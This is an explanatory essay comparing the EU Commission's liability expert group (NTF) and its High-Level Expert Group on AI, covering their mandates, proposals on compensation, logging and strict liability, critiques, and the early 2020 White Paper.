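# The European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies and Its High-Level Expert Group on AI Compared

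## The two expert groups: mandates, members and contacts

The European Commission, which proposes and enforces European Union laws, regularly takes advice from expert groups, which are panels of outsiders that it selects, usually through a public call for applications. Commission officials organise the groups' meetings, but the Commission does not have to follow their recommendations. In March 2018 it called for members of two groups concerned with new technology. It asked the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies (the liability group) whether compensation law could handle technologies such as self-driving cars and other AI systems. It asked the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG) for AI ethics guidelines and policy recommendations.

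The Commission divided the liability group into two formations. The Product Liability Directive formation advised on the EU's existing law on defective products. The New Technologies Formation (NTF) looked more broadly at liability for AI and similar technologies, and its November 2019 report is the natural counterpart to the HLEG's work.

### Liability law in outline

When one person harms another, the law must decide whether the victim bears the loss. Under *fault liability*, the person who caused the harm pays only if they acted carelessly or intentionally. Under *strict liability*, they must pay regardless of fault; legislatures mostly reserve this rule for activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully. The side that has the *burden of proof* on a disputed fact loses if it cannot prove it. The burden usually lies with the victim, which can be a serious obstacle with AI because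 the evidence may be in software that only the manufacturer can inspect.

Most of this law is national. The main exception is the Product Liability Directive, an EU law of 1985 that makes producers strictly liable for harm from defective products, although the victim still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between the two. Outside the directive, the same accident can have different legal outcomes in different countries. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, gives an example from road traffic. In Germany the keeper of a vehicle is strictly liable, and legislators deliberately kept that rule when they adapted the country's traffic law to automated vehicles. A pedestrian hit by an automated car would therefore have a fairly simple claim there, but in Malta, which relies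 on fault, the pedestrian would first have to find somebody who had been careless.

### Why there were two groups

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, asking the Commission to propose legislation on liability for robots and AI. The Commission responded with preparatory work instead of a bill. In its AI strategy of 25 April 2018, reproduced in the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)237* (2018), it acknowledged that some uses of AI could pose unfamiliar ethical and legal problems, such as liability and biased decisions. It promised ethics guidelines by the end of the year and, by mid-2019, a report on what the new technologies meant for the EU's safety and liability rules. It published a staff paper on liability on the same day as the strategy.

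By then recruitment was well under way. The European Commission (2018) had announced both calls for applications on 9 March, nearly seven weeks before the strategy. It did not explain there why it kept the two subjects apart, but its internal division of labour was probably the main reason. The liability group grew out of a review of the Product Liability Directive that had already begun, as Product Safety Letter's *EC Wants to Assemble Experts on New Technology* (2018) reported. Officials argued in the call that many current products had features that were rare or unknown in the 1980s, and that autonomous systems might behave in ways nobody could foresee when they were made. Ethics guidelines, by contrast, belonged to the new AI strategy.

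The departments in charge differed accordingly. DG CNECT, the Commission's directorate-general for communications networks and technology, ran the HLEG. According to *The European Commission has launched a call for experts*, a notice from the European automotive suppliers' association CLEPA, DG GROW, the department for industry and the internal market, managed both formations of the liability group. It ran the Product Liability Directive formation alone and the NTF jointly with DG CNECT and DG JUST, the justice and consumer department.

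### Two mandates

The Commission asked the NTF to assess whether existing liability schemes suited a market that now included AI, advanced robotics and connected devices, and whether they gave investors enough stability and users enough trust for the technologies to spread. The experts could recommend amendments where they found shortcomings, and were not limited to existing national or EU instruments.

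The NTF had to stay within non-contractual liability, the branch of law that covers harm between people whether or not they have a contract with each other. Safety rules and technical standards were outside its mandate. Safety rules are meant to prevent accidents, while liability rules determine who bears the loss afterwards.

In the European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, DG CNECT asked the HLEG for AI ethics guidelines and for recommendations on the medium- and long-term challenges of AI. It also asked the group to steer the European AI Alliance, an online forum open to any interested company, association or citizen. The guidelines were to cover fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work, democracy and the effect of AI on fundamental rights, including privacy, consumer protection and non-discrimination. Liability was not listed, but the group's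 general objective included recommendations on "ethical, legal and societal issues", which was broad enough for members to discuss liability if they wanted to.

The NTF addressed a narrow legal question across many technologies, including blockchain and the Internet of Things, while the HLEG addressed nearly all questions about AI alone. The HLEG's mandate explicitly included safety, which the NTF had to leave aside. Neither group had a mandate to design safety and liability rules together, although companies that build or use AI have to deal with both.

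Neither group's advice had legal force. DG CNECT stated in its call that the HLEG's documents would not bind the Commission to any specific follow-up, and the NTF's report opens with a disclaimer that it reflects only its authors' views.

### Members and working methods

The NTF had 16 members, most of them law professors, from 11 of the EU's then 28 member states. They included Christiane Wendehorst, president of the European Law Institute (an association of jurists), and the tort lawyers Ernst Karner and Bernhard Koch. Two institutions from the Product Liability Directive formation, the law firm Cooley and the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, attended as observers.

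DG CNECT had planned an HLEG of up to 30 people and ended up with 52, from companies, universities and civil society. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia. Other members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC. A small minority of members were lawyers, such as Karen Yeung and Nicolas Petit. Members received travel expenses but no pay.

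The working methods suited the two kinds of membership. The NTF worked like a legal research project. It met for the first time in June 2018 and nine more times up to May 2019, and from September 2018 the meetings were monthly, as the law firm Hogan Lovells reported on JD Supra. Members wrote papers on legal concepts such as causation, damage and insurance. They also examined six use cases with the help of technical experts:

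- autonomous cars
- smart homes
- blockchain and other distributed ledgers
- autonomous healthcare applications
- algorithmic decision-making in finance and other sectors
- drones

In March 2019 a drafting committee presented the structure of the final report, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI President Contributes to the Output of the European Commission's Expert Group* (2019).

With 52 members, the HLEG needed more structure. The European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), the slides for the group's October 2018 meeting in Helsinki, shows twelve subgroups, each with two rapporteurs, who were to deliver text in three rounds before Christmas. Pachl and Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl were the rapporteurs for the subgroup on regulation, the one closest to liability. Bonefeld-Dahl led DigitalEurope, a trade association of technology companies, so a consumer advocate and an industry representative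 had to agree on wording.

The HLEG's rule was to adopt its documents by consensus. If it came to a vote, a simple majority sufficed, and members who voted against or abstained could attach their reasons. A consensus rule presumably favours general statements over detailed ones, at least on questions that divide consumers from manufacturers. Such divisions arose in the Product Liability Directive formation, which also had a mixed membership. After four meetings, the Commission drew up a separate paper on the issues its experts could not agree on.

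### Contact between the groups

No one belonged to both the NTF and the HLEG. The annex to the NTF's report lists its 16 members, and the European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which cover the first meeting on 27 June 2018, list the HLEG's 52.

The Product Liability Directive formation may have included organisations that were also represented on the HLEG, but this is unproven. A lawyer who attended the formation's first meeting described it, in Freshfields' *Commission expert group discusses reform of the EU Product Liability Directive*, as a mixture of government representatives, organisations and private experts. Freshfields and the two observers, Cooley and Carlos III, certainly took part, but three participants are too few to settle the matter. An association could easily have sent one employee to this formation and another to the HLEG,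 where BEUC and DigitalEurope both had people.

The Commission planned for contact between the two groups. In its call for HLEG members, it promised that DG CNECT would facilitate interaction, "as appropriate", with other bodies, including "the expert group on liability". The Commission went further in its announcement of 9 March, stating that the HLEG would "gather and build on" relevant work by other experts and naming the liability group as an example.

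There is little sign that this happened. The liability group does not appear in the minutes of the HLEG's first meeting, although four officials from DG GROW and two from DG JUST attended. One participant asked for a legal framework to protect consumers alongside the ethical one, and the Commission agreed that implementation would have to cover legal protections.

The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) reports that several experts raised the risk of duplication and wanted the HLEG to coordinate with the Commission's other expert groups. Their concern was reasonable, because the test cases that participants suggested for the ethics guidelines that day included liability in smart homes and liability for self-driving cars, and the NTF was studying both.

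The HLEG held its joint sessions with a group of member state officials responsible for AI and the digitisation of industry. Its agenda for 8 November 2018, also titled *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), included 45 minutes of Commission presentations on EU projects that the group could build on. An official may well have spoken about liability then, but the agenda gives no details.

In January 2019, the NTF's members heard a DG CNECT official present the EU's cybersecurity framework and otherwise discussed their own drafts (European Law Institute, *Wendehorst at the EC Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies*, 2019). The background chapter of the NTF's report covers Parliament's resolution, the April 2018 strategy and a Commission paper of May 2019, but it does not mention the HLEG, which had published its ethics guidelines in April 2019.

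These documents record no joint session or formal exchange, but they do not cover every meeting, and some are only a few lines long. Both groups also invited outside specialists without listing their names, so a member of one group could have attended a meeting of the other without being named. If information passed between the groups, DG CNECT was the most likely channel, since it ran one and helped to manage the other.

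### Timeline

Even with regular contact, the calendar would have limited what either group could take from the other.

| Date | Liability group | HLEG |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2018 | Call for applications opens, until 30 April | Call for applications opens, until 9 April |
| June 2018 | Product Liability Directive formation first meets on 8 June; NTF first meets the same month | First meeting on 27 June |
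| September to November 2018 | Monthly NTF meetings begin | Workshop and meeting on 20 September; Helsinki meeting on 8–9 October; Brussels meeting on 8 November |
| December 2018 | | First draft of the ethics guidelines |
| January to March 2019 | NTF meetings on 15–16 January, 13–14 February and 13–14 March | Revised guidelines go to the Commission in March |
| April 2019 | NTF discusses its final report | Publication of the ethics guidelines |
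| May 2019 | Tenth and last NTF meeting | |
| June 2019 | | Publication of the policy and investment recommendations |
| 21 November 2019 | Publication of the NTF's report | |
| July 2020 | | Last two documents; the mandate ends |

The HLEG was supposed to build on the liability group's work, but it published its policy recommendations first, in late June 2019, as Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reported. The NTF's report followed almost five months later, based on the date given by the legal blog Inside Privacy. The HLEG could therefore have drawn on that report only in its extended second year, when it was turning the guidelines into a checklist and applying its recommendations to particular sectors, according to the European Commission's page about the group.

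The NTF had slightly more opportunity to read the HLEG's work than the HLEG had to read the NTF's. Its members could have read the draft ethics guidelines from December 2018 and the final version from April 2019. But they held their last meeting in May, a month before the HLEG published its recommendations on policy and regulation.

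## What the High-Level Expert Group on AI said about liability

The HLEG never drafted a liability rule. It discussed compensation only briefly, mostly under the heading of accountability, and left the legal choices to the Commission. It made its most concrete remarks on compensating victims in the first draft of its ethics guidelines, but cut them from the final version.

### The December 2018 draft

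The HLEG released the draft for public comment on 18 December 2018. It listed ten requirements for AI alphabetically, so accountability came first. Under that requirement, the group treated compensation as one of several ways to hold somebody to account. The options ranged from monetary compensation, such as "no-fault insurance", to establishing who was at fault, to reconciliation without payment. The choice could depend on the nature and weight of the activity and on how autonomously the system operated.

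The group gave two examples of how remedies might differ. If a system misread a claim for medicine and wrongly refused to reimburse it, money could compensate the claimant. To a victim of discrimination, an explanation and an apology might matter at least as much as money.

No-fault insurance pays injured people without anyone having to prove carelessness. New Zealand has run a scheme of this kind for accidents since 1974. The idea is attractive for AI because the cause of an accident may be hard to trace. The HLEG did not specify whether manufacturers, users or taxpayers should fund such a scheme, which injuries it would cover, or whether the insurer could recover its costs from the manufacturer of a defective product.

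The passage also mixed steps a company can choose to take, such as apologising or setting up a complaints procedure, with the question of whether liability law applies to the company, which only legislators and courts can decide. The draft was addressed mainly to the people who develop and use AI.

The HLEG seems to have recognised the limits of guidelines. In the draft's opening pages, it described them as no substitute for policymaking or regulation, which it would cover in its second document, then due in May 2019. The group may have dropped the passage on monetary compensation for this reason, or simply because the passage was vague.

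### The Ethics Guidelines of April 2019

The HLEG's final *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* came out on 8 April 2019. The group defined Trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but expressly left lawfulness aside. It assumed that companies would obey the law and gave no advice on how to do so. The guidelines mention the Product Liability Directive only in a list of laws that already applied to AI, alongside the General Data Protection Regulation and the anti-discrimination directives. The HLEG left it to the liability group to examine whether the Product Liability Directive worked well for software.

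Its guidance on the other two components consists of seven requirements:

- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions about a system and intervene in its operation.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the organisation protects personal data and controls the quality of data and access to it.
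- **Transparency:** the organisation can trace and explain the system's decisions, and people know that they are dealing with AI.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** developers avoid unfair bias and make systems accessible.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** developers consider the effects on society, democracy and the environment.
- **Accountability:** somebody takes responsibility for the system and its results, before and after it goes into use.

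Accountability is the requirement closest to liability, and the HLEG divided it into four parts. The first, auditability, means that auditors can assess the algorithms, the data and the design process. The audit should be independent if a system affects fundamental rights or safety. Auditability does not necessarily require companies to publish their business models or intellectual property.

On negative impacts, the group asked organisations to identify, document and minimise the harm their systems might do, in proportion to the risk. It also wanted protection for whistle-blowers, trade unions and others who raise legitimate concerns. When requirements conflict, for example because a more accurate system needs more personal data, the group said organisations should record which trade-off they chose and why. They should not proceed with the system in that form if no ethically acceptable trade-off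 exists.

The last part is redress, which means putting things right for a person who has suffered an unjust adverse impact. The HLEG asked for accessible mechanisms that provide adequate redress, with particular attention to vulnerable people. It linked this to its principle of fairness, under which people should be able to contest a decision made by an AI system or by the humans operating it. To do so, people must be able to find out which organisation is accountable.

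### Why redress is not a right to compensation

A company could follow this guidance without paying compensation. If a bank's software wrongly rejects a loan application, for example, the bank could tell the applicant how to complain, have an employee review the case, and reverse the decision. That may be all the applicant wants, and it would be faster than a lawsuit.

The HLEG's guidelines are of little use to a pedestrian whose leg is broken in a collision with a delivery robot. The robot's owner could have an excellent complaints procedure and still reject the complaint, and the pedestrian would then need a legal rule that identifies who must pay, on what conditions and for which losses. The guidelines contain no such rule, and the HLEG stated that they created no legal rights or obligations towards third parties. The pedestrian would have to rely on the Product Liability Directive or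 on national law.

The guidelines could still matter indirectly. In a case based on fault, a court has to decide what a careful company would have done, and a lawyer could cite the HLEG's requirements as evidence of good practice. A company that publicly promised to follow them and then did not might also breach consumer law. Both routes depend on law outside the guidelines and on the facts of the case.

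Auditability could also help victims meet the burden of proof, since they can more easily prove what went wrong if the company has kept records of the system's design and decisions. But the HLEG did not give victims access to those records, so only the company can use them.

Liability and insurance came up again in the checklist at the end of the guidelines, which companies could use to assess their own systems. The questions on safety included whether the company had considered an insurance policy for damage caused by the system, and whether it had taken liability and consumer protection rules into account. A company could answer "no" to both without legal consequence. Insurance, earlier presented as a possible means of compensating victims, was now treated as part of corporate risk management.

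### The policy recommendations of June 2019

The HLEG turned to legislation in its second document, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, published on 26 June 2019. The document contained 33 recommendations addressed to EU institutions and member states. Governance and regulation was only one of the eight areas they covered, alongside others such as the private sector, research, skills and funding.

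The group's main proposal on existing law, reported by Agence Europe, was a comprehensive mapping of the relevant EU legislation. The Commission was to examine whether AI affected each law's objectives, whether authorities could still monitor and enforce the law, and whether the law supported the ethical principles in the guidelines.

Civil liability was one of the fields for this review. The HLEG said the rules had to secure adequate compensation for harm and for violations of rights. It accepted either strict or fault-based liability as the means, and thought that compulsory insurance might also be needed.

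This standard leaves open the hardest choice, which is between strict and fault liability. If the delivery robot behaved in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, the injured pedestrian could still recover under strict liability but might get nothing under fault liability. A legislator could defend either rule as "adequate" for some technologies. The HLEG did not specify which technologies needed strict liability or when a company should have to disprove its responsibility. It did, however, reject legal personality for AI systems.

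The group also recommended regulating in proportion to risk, with stronger intervention where the potential harm was more likely or more serious, and a precautionary approach where the risk was unacceptable. This principle is mainly for rules that prevent harm. It applies only partly to compensation, because someone badly injured by a system that is safe on average suffers the same losses however unlikely the accident was. Risk matters to the choice between fault and strict liability, but the HLEG did not develop that connection.

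The HLEG's most specific idea for victims was procedural. For private-sector systems that could significantly affect people's lives, it asked policymakers only to consider the need for legal duties on companies to assess trustworthiness, keep their systems traceable and auditable, and provide procedures for prompt redress after mistakes or harm. Redress would then be an obligation instead of good practice. The group firmly proposed a review of existing law but left the Commission to decide on the new duties and compulsory insurance.

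### The documents of July 2020

The HLEG's last two documents added little on liability. The final assessment list, a revision of the 2019 checklist, included a question on whether companies had adopted "redress by design". This means planning from the start how to detect and correct wrong decisions, including those made by a system that is working as intended. The other document applied the 2019 recommendations to the public sector, healthcare, and manufacturing and the Internet of Things.

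### Criticism and replies

Much of the criticism concerned the HLEG's general approach to AI, but it has consequences for compensation. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, published its objections on the day the recommendations came out. It called Trustworthy AI a voluntary framework and argued that the HLEG's overriding aim was to get companies and governments to adopt AI as soon as possible. Access Now wanted safeguards, red lines and enforcement mechanisms instead. Its European policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, was a member of the HLEG.

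The objection applies especially to redress. Liability law is a form of enforcement because an injured person can sue a company without waiting for a regulator to act. Voluntary redress lacks the threat of a lawsuit, and the company judges complaints against itself.

Access Now welcomed the recommendations' calls to ban mass-scale scoring of citizens and to strengthen limits on biometrics, and insisted that EU institutions turn them into concrete policy.

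Michael Veale, a law lecturer at University College London, criticised the group more broadly in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020). He found significant deficits in how it framed the issues, whom it represented and what expertise it drew on. He also argued that it had failed to acknowledge questions of power and infrastructure in the information economy. He cites an April 2019 article in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, an HLEG member, had already called the guidelines "ethics washing".

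Veale's headings help to explain why the HLEG offered so little on liability. If the task is to encourage people to use AI, compensation is mainly a way to make them trust it, and the details of who pays can be settled later. Representation probably mattered too. BEUC could speak for consumers, but a passer-by injured by somebody else's machine is not its customer and has no trade association. As for expertise, the group had only a few lawyers, and a workable compensation rule requires detailed knowledge of causation, damage and insurance.

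In *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, the British technology trade association techUK objected that the HLEG sometimes overlooked existing legislation. It wanted policymakers to take account of that law before they imposed extra processes, such as the mandatory assessment, on companies, especially small ones. The HLEG's proposal to map existing law partly answered this objection, but the group suggested possible new duties in the same document, before anyone had done the mapping.

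Some members defended the result. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* says that the organisation's founders, including HLEG members Catelijne Muller and Virginia Dignum, were proud of their contribution. ALLAI counted more than 100 recommendations and listed a ban on mass-scale scoring first in its selection, followed by restraint in the surveillance of individuals. This endorsement did not address the critics' arguments, but it shows that members saw more in the document than a programme for selling AI.

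The HLEG's mandate is a better defence of its work on liability. An advisory group cannot create enforceable rights, and the Commission had given the detailed study of liability to another group. This excuses the HLEG for not drafting a compensation scheme, but it is a weaker excuse for the vagueness of its advice. Its mandate included legal issues, so it could have recommended strict liability for particular uses of AI, or a change in the burden of proof, and left the drafting to the Commission.

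## What the liability group proposed, and where the two groups agreed and differed

The HLEG left open who should pay when AI causes harm, and on what conditions. The NTF's November 2019 report dealt almost entirely with these questions and set out 34 numbered findings. The group wanted to keep the existing mix of fault and strict liability, but to change the rules where new technologies made a justified claim too hard to win.

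### Why existing law fell short

The NTF concluded that the laws of the member states already gave people harmed by AI and other new technologies at least basic protection. But it was concerned that some victims would still go uncompensated or face an unreasonably expensive lawsuit. It attributed this risk to seven features of the technologies: complexity, opacity, openness to updates and outside data, autonomy, limited predictability, dependence on data, and vulnerability to cyberattacks.

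One of its examples is a smoke detector that stays silent during a fire. Bad wiring may be visible, but to find an error in the built-in software, an expert has to analyse the code and check whether it suits the hardware. The analysis is harder still if the software has changed itself by learning from new data. The victim has to decide whether to pay for it without knowing whether the claim will succeed.

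The NTF also objected to treating similar accidents differently. National rules that make employers liable for their staff may require a hospital to pay for a surgeon's mistake. But if a surgical robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen, the patient may get nothing, because nobody was careless. The NTF proposed making the hospital liable for the robot to the same extent as for the surgeon (finding 18).

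The liability group discussed at length how a court should decide whether a robot had performed badly, but reached no final conclusion. It leaned towards judging machines by the human standard until they became safer than people, and after that by comparable machines on the market (finding 19).

### The proposed rules

The central proposal was strict liability for the operator, the person who controls the risk of running a technology and benefits from it (findings 9 to 11). The NTF preferred this term to "owner" or "user" because someone else may control the risk. The owner of a self-driving car decides when and where to travel, but the manufacturer may choose the route and speed through its software, supply updates and decide when the car needs maintenance. The NTF called the owner the frontend operator and the manufacturer the backend operator, and wanted strict liability to fall on whichever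 had more control over the risk. Ideally, legislators would decide in advance which operator that was.

This liability would apply only to some technologies. The NTF had in mind systems that operate in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots above a certain weight and speed. It did not regard novelty as a sufficient reason for this liability. The liability would usually not cover smart home appliances or stationary surgical and industrial robots, because few people are exposed to them and contracts or workers' compensation schemes already protect those people.

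The NTF wanted to extend producers' existing strict liability (findings 13 to 15). The 1985 Product Liability Directive focused on the moment a product entered the market. The NTF proposed that producers should also be liable for defects that arise later, for as long as they control the updates. A missing security update could therefore count as a defect.

It also wanted to remove the development risk defence, which protects a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on sale. The finding rules the defence out completely, but the explanation excludes it only where the producer could predict that unforeseen developments might occur. This is probably almost always true of a product that keeps learning after its sale. Where proving a defect would be disproportionately difficult or expensive, the producer would have to prove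 that there was none.

Fault liability would remain for everything else, with clearer duties for operators, who would have to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it (finding 16). These duties would apply even where strict liability also applied. For example, a retailer that kept its delivery drones flying through a forecast storm could be liable both for the inherent risk of drones and for its own carelessness.

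The NTF would require producers to build in logging, meaning automatic records of how the technology operates, if the records are typically essential for establishing what happened and the cost and side effects are proportionate (findings 20 and 21). It thought a self-driving car should keep such records but a talking doll should not, because the doll would have to record children's conversations. If the records were missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, a court would presume that they would have proved the victim's point, though the defendant could rebut this with other evidence (finding 22).

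The burden of proof would also shift if a company broke a safety rule designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred (finding 24). Only rules adopted by lawmakers would count, so ignoring the HLEG's voluntary guidelines would not shift the burden. The NTF considered a presumption in favour of companies that had followed the rules, but rejected it because new threats appear faster than anyone can write rules against them.

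### A delivery robot without records

Suppose a retailer's delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian on a public street. The maker did not build in any logging, and nobody can reconstruct what the robot detected or did just before the collision.

Under the AI HLEG's guidelines, the maker should have made the robot's decisions traceable, and the retailer should have arranged human oversight, such as an employee who could stop the robot remotely. The retailer should now offer the pedestrian a way to seek redress, although she could not sue under the guidelines.

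Under the NTF's proposals, the pedestrian would have a strict liability claim against the operator if the robot was heavy and fast enough to qualify. The operator would normally be the retailer, which sends the robot out and profits from the deliveries. If the maker continuously controlled the robot's software and movements, it might have more control over the risk than the retailer, in which case the pedestrian's strict liability claim would be against the maker.

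She would still have to prove that the robot caused her injury. The retailer might say that she tripped before the robot reached her. Because the records are missing, the court would presume that the robot hit her if the maker should have built in logging. The retailer would then have to prove otherwise, perhaps with footage from a street camera. The NTF did not say whether a delivery robot needs logging, but its criteria probably require it, since the robot moves among strangers and its records raise fewer privacy problems than a doll's recordings of children.

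If the retailer had to compensate the pedestrian only because of the missing records, it could then recover the money from the maker (finding 23). If a witness had seen the robot hit her, the retailer would lose even without the presumption, so it could not use this claim. It could still seek a contribution from the maker if the robot was defective.

The NTF discussed a similar accident whose cause was unclear. The robot may have been defective from the start, the retailer may have missed an update, or an employee may have overloaded it. Alternatively, a hacker may have taken control, teenagers may have jumped on it, or a roof tile may have fallen. If the causes on the retailer's side were together significantly more likely than the others, the retailer would have to prove that none of them was responsible, and the victim would not have to identify which one was.

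The two approaches fit together well in this example. Under the NTF's rules, a maker that saved money on logging could have to pay for the accident, which gives makers a good reason to follow the HLEG's advice on traceability.

### Point-by-point comparison

The fit does not seem to result from coordination. The NTF's report never cites the HLEG, even in its 137 footnotes.

| Point | NTF | HLEG |
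|---|---|---|
| Legal personality for AI | Unnecessary for liability | Policymakers should not introduce it |
| Traceability | Legal duty to build in logging where proportionate; missing records count against the defendant | Part of voluntary guidelines; policymakers should consider a legal duty for some private-sector systems |
| Human oversight | Operators who fail to monitor a system may be at fault | People should be able to intervene in a system's operation |
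| Grading by risk | Determines whether strict or fault liability applies | Determines how strongly to regulate |
| Insurance | Compulsory for some frequent or severe risks | May need to be compulsory |
| Technologies | AI, the Internet of Things, blockchain and others | AI |
| Harm | Mainly injury and damage to property or data | Also discrimination and other violations of rights |

The two groups came closest on legal personality, which would make an AI system liable in its own right, much as a company is liable separately from its shareholders. The European Parliament had asked the Commission in 2017 to consider this for robots. The NTF objected that a liable car would need money to compensate victims, so somebody would have to fund it or buy its insurance. If that money ran out, victims would try to sue the people who benefited from the car's operation. If it covered as much as victims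 could already recover under existing rules, giving the car legal personality would change nothing.

The NTF limited this conclusion to liability and took no position on, for example, whether an AI system could sit on a company's board. The HLEG's advice was broader. In *Will the EU face AI's ethical, legal and political challenges*, COMECE, which represents the EU's Catholic bishops, described that advice as a "clear statement" against legal personality for AI systems or robots. By January 2020, when the NTF's report was due to go before Parliament's legal affairs committee, Agence Europe was predicting in *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments' regarding liability* that the Commission might ignore Parliament's earlier request.

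Bertolini's study for the European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), wrongly states in its key findings that the Commission's expert groups proposed electronic personhood. Both groups had advised against it, and one of the study's footnotes cites the page where the NTF did so.

Both groups addressed human oversight of systems that people control less and less. The HLEG focused on prevention, calling for more testing and stricter governance the less oversight people can exercise over a system. The NTF concentrated on who pays, and argued that liability should move towards the company that shapes a system's algorithms as the person who switches the system on loses control over the details. It also noted that some traffic laws would need revision because they presuppose a human driver (finding 12).

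Both groups considered risk, but for different purposes. The HLEG's risk-based approach was mainly about prevention, and it covered risks to rights as well as to safety. The NTF used risk to choose between two kinds of liability, and its examples are heavy objects moving among people. A system that screens job applicants could therefore be high-risk for the HLEG and still fall outside the NTF's strict liability.

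The NTF generally supported compulsory insurance but saw practical problems with it. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and a new technology has few. If the law required insurance and no insurer would sell it, nobody could use the technology. The NTF suggested that legislators could limit the amount payable or accept other financial guarantees. It also proposed compensation funds for victims of uninsured or unidentified technology, and possibly a scheme for people seriously injured by hackers (finding 34). The HLEG did not go into these problems.

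The two groups differed most in the kinds of harm they covered. Strict liability usually covers physical injury and damage to property, and the NTF did not propose to change that. It noted that some countries compensate purely financial losses only if there was a contract or a breach of a specific rule. It discussed privacy briefly, noting that the General Data Protection Regulation already gave victims of data protection breaches a claim. Its main addition was damage to data, for instance when a hacker deletes somebody's files from a cloud server (finding 32).

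A job applicant rejected by a biased algorithm would get little new from either group. The HLEG recognised this harm but proposed no legal claim for it, and the detailed claims the NTF designed were mostly for other kinds of harm. The NTF's proposals to make fault easier to prove might help the applicant, if national law compensated the loss. This gap is serious because many AI systems make decisions about people without any physical contact with them.

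### Objections to the NTF's proposals

Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo had already reviewed the NTF's report in 2021. They agreed with much of its diagnosis but doubted that its proposed rules would allocate losses fairly and efficiently.

They thought the NTF had grouped too many technologies together. Autonomy, for instance, means little for a prosthetic hand that is supposed to obey its wearer, and something quite different for a trading algorithm. Existing law treats medical malpractice, traffic accidents and financial services separately, and they saw no reason to merge them just because all three now use AI. They favoured separate rules for each class of application, as the EU already had for drones.

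The NTF had partly anticipated this. It stated that no single solution could suit every risk (finding 4), and in its proposals it treated cars differently from dolls and delivery robots differently from surgical ones. This answer works for strict liability and logging, which depend on the product, but less well for the rules on proving fault and causation, which are meant to apply to all the technologies together.

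Bertolini and Episcopo also found the line between high and low risk too uncertain, because a company could not know which standard applied to it until a court decided, and because there is often little data on how dangerous a new technology is. They questioned the emphasis on public spaces, since a smart home system could start a fire that kills the residents and their guests. They also questioned the emphasis on movement, since diagnostic software can cause severe harm without moving.

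The NTF had recommended that legislators specify who is liable and in what circumstances, which would remove much of the uncertainty. The critics replied, in effect, that a full list of high-risk technologies would make the general category unnecessary. That goes too far, because legislators would still need a reason to include delivery robots and exclude kettles. The victims of the fire could sue the producer under strict liability if the system was defective, with help on the burden of proof. The diagnostic software is a harder case. The patient might have a claim against the producer or the hospital, but the NTF gave no convincing reason for limiting strict operator liability to machines that move when other machines can cause equally severe harm.

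The critics' third objection was that the NTF relied too heavily on rules of evidence. Phrases such as "disproportionate difficulties or costs" are vague, and courts in different countries would probably interpret them differently. Logging would not necessarily help either, because a company could avoid the presumption by handing over all its records, and the victim would then have to pay an expert to find and explain the relevant part. For a small claim, that could cost more than the damages. Bertolini and Episcopo suggested it might be better to presume both the defect and the causal link, and let the company disprove them.

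The NTF had considered some of this. It wanted victims to receive the records in a readable format, and it listed the difficulty of interpreting data among the reasons for making causation easier to prove (finding 26). It did not propose a uniform rule on causation because it did not want to interfere with national court procedure. Strict liability would also leave victims with less to prove, but many technologies would remain under fault liability, where the objection about small claims is strong.

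Bertolini and Episcopo also worried about the number of possible defendants, since the victim of a self-driving car crash might have claims against the producer, the backend operator and the owner. They wanted one party to be responsible for the initial claim, with any division of the cost left until later. The NTF partly addressed this problem. Where companies jointly supply parts of one system and nobody can tell which part failed, it proposed that the victim could claim the full amount from any of them (findings 29 and 30). This helps with a smart home built by several firms, but does not cover a car owner who has no part in supplying the system.

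Finally, they considered the NTF's rejection of legal personality too general. For some applications, a registered entity with its own capital and insurance might give victims a single defendant. By 2025 Bertolini had concluded that existing and reasonably foreseeable technologies did not seem to need legal personality for liability purposes. He instead recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, to be borne by a single operator who controls the system and profits from its use. This is close to the NTF's proposal, except that the victim would not have to work out which of several operators had more control.

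## How the Commission used both groups' work in the 2020 White Paper and after

On 9 January 2020, seven weeks after the NTF's report came out, Dirk Staudenmayer, who headed the contract law unit at DG JUST, explained the experts' findings to Parliament's legal affairs committee. He said the report was not the Commission's official line and that the Commission still had no position of its own, according to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing by a digital security industry association. He said more firmly that product safety rules would have to cover cybersecurity risks.

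The Commission published two documents on 19 February 2020. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* presented options for promoting and regulating AI. Its *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* was the study it had promised for mid-2019 in its AI strategy. Neither document changed the law, and the Commission invited comments on both.

### How the HLEG's requirements became proposed duties

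More than 350 organisations tested the HLEG's checklist in the second half of 2019. In the White Paper, the Commission concluded from their feedback that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. It did not say which requirements were already covered, but it probably meant privacy, non-discrimination and parts of safety, since it listed the General Data Protection Regulation, several equality directives and the product safety rules among the laws that already applied to AI.

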